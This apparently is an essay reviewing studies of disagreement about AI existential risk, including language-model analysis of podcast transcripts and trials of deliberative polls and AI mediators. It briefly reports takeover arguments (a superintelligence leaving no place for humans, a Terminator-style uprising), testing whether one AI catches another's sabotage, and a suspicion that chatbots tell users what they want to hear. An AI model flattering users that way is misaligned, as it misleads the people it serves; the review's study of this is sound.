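Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, expects AI to make society richer, while the investor Ray Dalio thinks automation is an emergency that calls for a serious plan. The models found four roots of their disagreement, and three involve a premise that Dalio didn't state. One of these premises is that a situation which harms many people requires emergency action even if it benefits the average person.

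The premise that harm to many people always calls for an emergency plan fits Dalio's conclusion, but so would others. Someone could reject that premise and still want a plan because angry workers might bring down a government. A reviewer who sees only the summary might reasonably accept either premise. The model may also draw on its training data about a famous guest and add something the guest believes but didn't rely on in the interview.

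The best check would be to show the guests their own chains and ask whether they hold the unstated premises. The researchers don't report doing this. They could also delete a premise that a guest stated and see whether the models restore it or supply a plausible substitute. This would show how often the models can recover a real assumption, without requiring new interviews.

### Podcast guests and AI safety researchers

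The models compared speakers in the existential-risk debate with each other, including AI researchers such as Stuart Russell and Demis Hassabis, the commentator Tucker Carlson and the film-maker Alex Garland. The most common pessimistic argument, made by 12 speakers, is that a superintelligence will pursue goals that leave no place for humans. Another four described a hostile uprising like the one in *The Terminator*. Each conclusion counts equally, so a speaker who draws several has more influence on the results than a speaker who draws only one.

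The method mostly misses disagreements among AI safety researchers because it compares only optimists with pessimists. Christiano and Yudkowsky argued for weeks about how suddenly AI will advance, but both would probably count as pessimists about existential risk, so the models would never compare their views.

The method can also miss disagreements about priorities. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* opens with LeCun calling the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else". The models sort conclusions about power into a separate topic, and their instructions exclude differences of emphasis. The table would therefore show that LeCun worries less than Yampolskiy about losing control of AI, but not that he considers the concentration of power a bigger danger.

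Some of the paired interviews were recorded years apart. Dalio spoke to Fridman before ChatGPT existed, more than 300 episodes before Altman did. Some of their disagreement about jobs might have disappeared if they had spoken in the same week. The researchers found that later episodes were slightly more pessimistic, so the date of an interview seems to matter.

Guests may also have private reasons they don't share on a podcast. Speakers from industry were less likely to be pessimistic than academics, perhaps because they know more about the technology or are reluctant to tell a large audience that their products are dangerous. No analysis of a transcript can recover reasons that a speaker withholds, as Yudkowsky did in 2021. People can be wrong about why they believe something, in which case even a perfect chain would only record how they justify it.

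### Does it match the adversarial collaboration?

Koçak and colleagues say the 2023 adversarial collaboration concluded, as they did, that the disagreement comes from different causal models and forecasts rather than moral conflict. They use this to defend their method against the charge that it overlooks values. If they are right, a few language models can recover from old recordings much of what 22 people found in eight weeks of discussion.

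Rosenberg and colleagues named four drivers of disagreement: how soon AI will far surpass humans, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone will remain difficult, and how well society will respond. All four also appear in the catalogue of 38 optimistic and 32 pessimistic arguments from the podcast, but with different prominence. The 2023 skeptics put the difficulty of killing everyone among their best arguments, while only one of the 38 optimistic arguments, made by a single guest, explicitly relies on it.

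The agreement about values is weaker support than it seems. The 2023 participants were forecasting whether AI would cause a catastrophe, and a forecast shouldn't depend on how bad the catastrophe would be, so we would expect them to report few moral disagreements whatever their values. They might have reported more moral disagreements if the organisers had asked how much economic growth people should give up to reduce the risk.

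The five types also don't properly fit what may be the deepest disagreement in 2023, over how far to trust long theoretical arguments. The researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about what counts as good evidence. When the models compared Yudkowsky with the investor Marc Andreessen, one root disagreement was whether arguments for existential risk make any testable claims. The models labelled it factual, but Rosenberg and colleagues would probably see it as a difference in worldview.

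The podcast analysis also can't measure how much a disagreement matters, which the conditional forecasts did in 2023. A root isn't necessarily a crux. For example, LeCun might accept that AI will advance suddenly and still think the danger is overstated because he trusts good AIs to stop rogue ones.

Forecasts about 2030 and forecasts about 2100 also count as the same type here. This hides one of the main results from 2023, that expectations about the next few years explained little of the disagreement. A reader who saw that forecasts make up a quarter of the roots might conclude that waiting a few years will show who is right.

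### What it can do for listeners and for speakers

A legislator who has to vote on an AI law is unlikely to listen to hundreds of podcast episodes. The researchers' catalogue groups the 70 arguments about existential risk under five questions, such as whether people can engineer an AI's motives and whether precaution is premature, and shows how many speakers made each argument. The legislator could use it to prepare questions for witnesses, then check the important premises against the transcripts. This seems a sensible use because it doesn't require every root to be correct. The paper doesn't test whether readers of the catalogue understand the debate better than people who listen to a few episodes.

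The method can't show whether the analysis changed the speakers' minds, because they gave their interviews beforehand and the researchers don't report asking for their views again. A model placed Yampolskiy's premise about second chances next to one of LeCun's, but that doesn't mean LeCun has answered it.

Some guests have appeared more than once, so the researchers could compare the same person's chains across appearances. They might start with the 40 pairs they excluded, in which one person supplied both an optimistic and a pessimistic conclusion. If a premise is missing from a guest's later interview, the guest may have changed their mind, or Fridman may have asked about something else.

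## Controlled and before-and-after evidence on whether structured discussion changes minds

Podcast transcripts can't show whether a discussion changed anyone's mind. Forecasts barely moved in the 2023 collaboration, which had no comparison group. Researchers have run larger and better controlled studies of scientists who work with their rivals, citizens who debate policy and people who argue with chatbots. Few of these studies concern AI risk, and those that do mostly involve people fairly new to the subject.

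### Why answers change when minds don't

Regression to the mean can make a discussion appear to change minds when it didn't. Suppose 100 people all think, on reflection, that the risk from AI is about 20%, but their answers vary from day to day, so that half happen to say 10% and half say 30%. If organisers invite the 50 who said 30% to a discussion and then ask them again, about half will now say 10%, so the group's average will fall from 30% to about 20% even if the discussion had no effect. If the organisers left 25 of the 50, chosen at random, out of the discussion, they would see a similar fall in that group and know that the discussion didn't cause it. A comparison group also accounts for news that comes out between the two surveys, but not for participants' wish to please the organisers.

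People's starting ratings may also depend on when researchers ask for them. In some trials, chatbots have talked people out of conspiracy theories. *Just the Facts* (2026) points out that participants in the original experiment wrote down their evidence before they rated how strongly they believed the theory. Writing out the evidence can expose its gaps, which may change the rating, so the new trial has some people give their rating first. An interviewer who asks an AI researcher to explain her view before asking for her starting forecast could have the same problem.

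### Scientists who worked with their rivals

*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* presents responses from 29 of the 87 people contacted who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, mostly in psychology. Ten (34%) reported that beliefs had shifted, seven (24%) reported no shift, and twelve (41%) gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated.

Some people in the "complicated" group rejected the question. One wrote that science is about theory and evidence, so scientists' prior beliefs don't matter. Others said the joint studies had shown when their own hunch holds and when their rival's does, or that each theory had "evolved a bit". They may have learned a lot. For example, a psychologist who used to think an effect always occurs, and now thinks it occurs only under time pressure, has changed her mind about something important but could still say her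 theory survived.

The 34% is hard to interpret because the survey asked whether "either of you" had shifted, so a yes could mean that only the rival had. No respondent said the results favoured their rival's view more than their own, and five complained that their rival hadn't changed enough. Perhaps the winners were more willing to answer the survey, or people on both sides remember the results as favouring them. One person who had refereed several of these projects thought both sides had usually exaggerated beforehand.

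Nobody had recorded these scientists' beliefs at the start, so the survey relies on their memories. It also includes only scientists whose projects had finished or nearly finished, so it leaves out anyone who gave up halfway because the other side seemed impossible to work with.

Asking for beliefs in advance avoids the memory problem. *Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies* reports how plausible teams of researchers found the hypothesis that religious people report higher well-being, before and after they analysed data on it. Afterwards, 45% of the teams found it more plausible, 10% less plausible, and 45% hadn't moved. Researchers can evidently change their minds when they see data, though 74% of the teams had considered the hypothesis likely beforehand, so for most of them the change meant becoming surer of what they already thought.

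Convergence is more impressive when it happens between opponents. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) describes a dispute over how people judge crowds. People tend to overestimate the share of minority faces in a display, and two camps disagreed about whether they do so even more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority where the viewers live. Language models organised the competing claims and proposed experiments, which the researchers turned into two studies. The studies found that people do overestimate more in this case, and the camps' confidence in the key hypotheses converged.

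Mellers and colleagues didn't compare their collaboration with one that had no AI, so we can't tell how much the language models helped. The experiments may have helped most, since they answered a question both camps had agreed to ask.

### Deliberative polls

A deliberative poll surveys a sample of citizens, gives them balanced briefing material, lets them discuss it in small groups and question experts, then surveys them again. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analyses three online deliberative polls. Two of these, which the organisers ran with the technology company Meta, had randomly assigned comparison groups that only filled in the two surveys. The table lists the deliberators' figure first and the comparison group's second.

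| | 2022 poll | 2023 poll |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Bullying and safety in virtual worlds | How generative AI should treat its users |
| People | 6,342 / 6,101 | 1,529 / 1,094 |
| Median change in disagreement | −4.0% / −6.8% | −9.3% / −5.8% |
| Questions on which disagreement grew | 39% / 3% | 9% / 2% |
| Median rank correlation | 0.248 / 0.296 | 0.327 / 0.385 |

Disagreement here means the variance of the answers. In the 2022 poll, answers to the typical question converged more among people who answered it twice without deliberating than among those who deliberated. Without this comparison group, the organisers might have concluded that deliberation brings people together. Deliberation made the change in disagreement vary more from question to question, with opinions spreading out on some and converging on others.

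Goyal and colleagues also measured whether the order of people from most to least in favour of a rule changed. If everyone moves halfway towards the average, disagreement falls but the order stays the same. They took every possible pair of people and subtracted the share of pairs that swapped order from the share that kept it. The result, called Kendall's rank correlation, is 1 if no pair swaps and falls as more pairs do. On 97% of the questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023, it was lower among people who deliberated than among those who didn't.

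The effect is very consistent but small. A correlation of 0.248 means that about 38% of pairs swapped order, and 0.296 means about 35%. Deliberation therefore reversed only two or three extra pairs in every hundred, and the figure for 2023 is similar. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the extra swaps come from people who reconsidered their views, but they could also come from people who had become less sure what they thought and answered more haphazardly. Only one group received the briefing material and heard the experts, so the comparison tests the whole event rather than the conversations alone.

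The third poll, held in 2021 with 38 American colleges, had 617 participants and covered subjects such as electoral reform and a wealth tax. In this poll, Goyal and colleagues could link what each small group discussed to how its members' opinions changed. A language model rated 6,232 statements on how far they supported the proposal, whether they gave examples or anecdotes, and whether they contained new ideas.

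When a group's comments were one point more supportive of a proposal (on a 0 to 2 scale), its members' average opinion moved about 1.6 points further towards it (on a 0 to 10 scale). Among members who had said nothing about the proposal, the difference was 1.2 points. The link between comments and opinion change was stronger when speakers gave examples or anecdotes, but not detectably different when they introduced new ideas.

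This poll had no comparison group, and the briefing material could have persuaded people before they spoke. The rating for examples also doesn't measure whether an argument is sound. A vivid story about a misbehaving chatbot would score well even if it had little relevance to extinction.

### Two studies of arguments about AI risk

Kestin and Soares's Harvard audience raised its estimate of the risk by about six percentage points on average. Kestin and Soares also grouped people by how much they had already heard about the subject.

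| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Before the event, familiarity had no significant link with people's estimates, which gives little support to the idea that the self-described experts started too high to rise. The fall in the experts' estimates comes from just two people, each of whom may have moved by a single answer box, and some boxes covered 20 percentage points.

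Although the event was titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it may have given experts reasons to lower their estimates. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then spent about 35 minutes answering Kestin, who raised counterarguments. One was that language models learn from human writing, so they may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better placed to judge such points.

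The pattern in the table is plausible, but the study may exaggerate it. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, when someone shaken by the talk might have underestimated how much she had known before. Of the 129 people who completed the first survey, 40 couldn't be matched to a second one, and they may have been less impressed than the others. The speaker and the moderator also wrote the study, and the event was built around a book that Soares had co-written.

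A more informal survey, AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, did include a comparison. It consisted of four polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven short texts, and then gave a new estimate. Ten of the texts argued that AI is dangerous. The eleventh had the same introduction, which presented it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but the text said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

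In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. If people who change their answer are equally likely to move up or down, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 17. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%.

The text about music raised estimates less than most of the others, but readers found it the third most compelling. It was a useful comparison because its introduction hinted at the expected answer as strongly as the others did. Only about 45 people can have read each text, though, so the ranking may be mostly noise. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates much more, in both directions, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice.

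AI Impacts at first printed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people who saw both, 21 lowered their estimate and seven raised it. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. So whether an argument for AI risk makes newcomers more or less worried can depend on whether they read counterarguments with it.

Newcomers' reactions tell us little about researchers with settled views. If an argument is good enough to double the odds of catastrophe, a newcomer who starts at 10% should move to about 18% on hearing it. A researcher who first heard it ten years ago may also say 10%, but her estimate already takes the argument into account, so hearing it again shouldn't move her. In a before-and-after survey, she would look stubborn. For the same reason, the newcomers' large shift at Harvard doesn't mean that the talk would persuade skeptical researchers, who would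 need new evidence or an argument they hadn't considered.

### Trials with AI mediators and debating partners

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine searches for statements that people with opposing views can endorse. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* Each member of a small group writes an opinion, for instance on whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The program simulates an election with these predicted rankings and shows the group the winners. People then criticise the statement they like best, and the program revises it.

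In a 2023 trial, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. But *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), which puts the sample at 5,734 UK residents, notes that positions tended to shift towards the majority view. The revised statements nonetheless gave minority opinions more than their proportional weight. As in a Delphi study, the shift could reflect persuasion or conformity.

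A chatbot can also prepare people for a discussion. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) put 1,173 Americans into groups of three to discuss one of three policies, such as the use of live facial recognition by police. Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their reasons and their opponents' reasons. Others answered similar questions in writing or watched an unrelated video. The table shows how far people moved on average on a seven-point scale.

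| | Before the discussion | Over the whole study |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Writing | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Video | 0.24 | 0.79 |

The chatbot made people reconsider earlier, but it didn't make them change more overall. It also seemed to improve the discussions, which a language model scored for qualities such as justification and respect. If Li and colleagues had surveyed people only before the discussion, they might have concluded that the chatbot was much better at changing minds.

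The video group also gives a rough idea of how much answers vary without a relevant cause. Its members' answers moved by 0.24 points after an irrelevant video, then by 0.70 points during the discussion. Talking to people who disagree therefore probably did change opinions, at least for a few minutes. We can't be sure, because everyone took part in a discussion and nobody answered the questions again a week later.

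Talking to a chatbot about a policy doesn't seem to reduce disagreement the way talking to other people can. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans discuss policies from earlier deliberative polls with one of six language models, while a comparison group chatted about travel. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Their average opinions tended to move in the same direction as in the polls, which didn't happen in the travel group.

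But the gap between Democrats and Republicans, which had narrowed in the polls, didn't narrow after the chatbot conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that chatbots are more likely than human opponents to tell people what they want to hear, though they didn't test this.

A chatbot meant to argue back may do better. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, assigned 527 Americans to argue for or against their own view, either with a chatbot or in an essay. People who defended their own view against the chatbot moved further towards the other side than people who defended it in an essay. The chatbot made no such difference for people who argued the other side. This suggests that hearing good objections helps more than inventing them, but only 58 people wrote essays, so the comparison is uncertain.

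Participants' opinions of an AI facilitator are a poor guide to its effects. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three discussed how to divide money between charities. AI facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, though it was already so high that it had little room to rise. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, often because they thought it included everyone, although people's shares of the conversation were no more equal with one. The facilitators also reduced one charity's share of the money by up to 5.5 percentage points, possibly because they kept repeating unusual proposals.

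These trials can show that opinions changed, but showing that they improved requires questions with correct answers. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups choosing the best of several candidates were right 56.5% of the time with an AI facilitator and 32.6% of the time without one. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people with mainstream or skeptical beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change judged factual claims more accurately after hearing two AI advisers argue opposite sides than after consulting one adviser.

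### What probably applies to AI safety researchers

None of these trials recruited AI safety researchers, but the same measurement problems almost certainly apply to them. Some participants in the 2023 collaboration gave different overall forecasts from one question to the next, so at least part of any small shift between two surveys is probably noise. Researchers who enjoy a discussion may also overestimate how much it helped them, as the charity groups and the readers of argument maps did.

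Results from adversarial collaborations probably apply to disputes that an experiment can settle, such as whether one AI model can catch another's sabotage. I expect much less from them on whether a superintelligence would kill everyone. *Realism about the external world* (2026), which reports an adversarial collaboration between theorists, warns that it can be much harder to "pry a theorist from their theory" without an experiment.

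AI mediation might help researchers who want different policies draft a joint statement, since the Habermas Machine does something similar for citizens. A joint statement is easier to reach than agreement on a probability, because people can endorse outside audits for different reasons. The deliberative polls are a weaker guide, because their participants received briefing material on subjects that many had probably never studied, whereas safety researchers have often read the main arguments on both sides. The newcomers' shifts at Harvard are the weakest guide, for the same reason.

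A trial with safety researchers would need more people than the 2023 collaboration had. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, about the size of the chatbot's effect on the quality of discussions, the organisers would need roughly 175 people in each of two groups. If they collected forecasts beforehand, and these had a correlation of 0.8 with the later ones, about 63 in each group would be enough, though in total that is still almost six times as many people as took part in 2023. The organisers would also have to stop the two groups from discussing the arguments with each other, which would be difficult because many people in the field already know one another.
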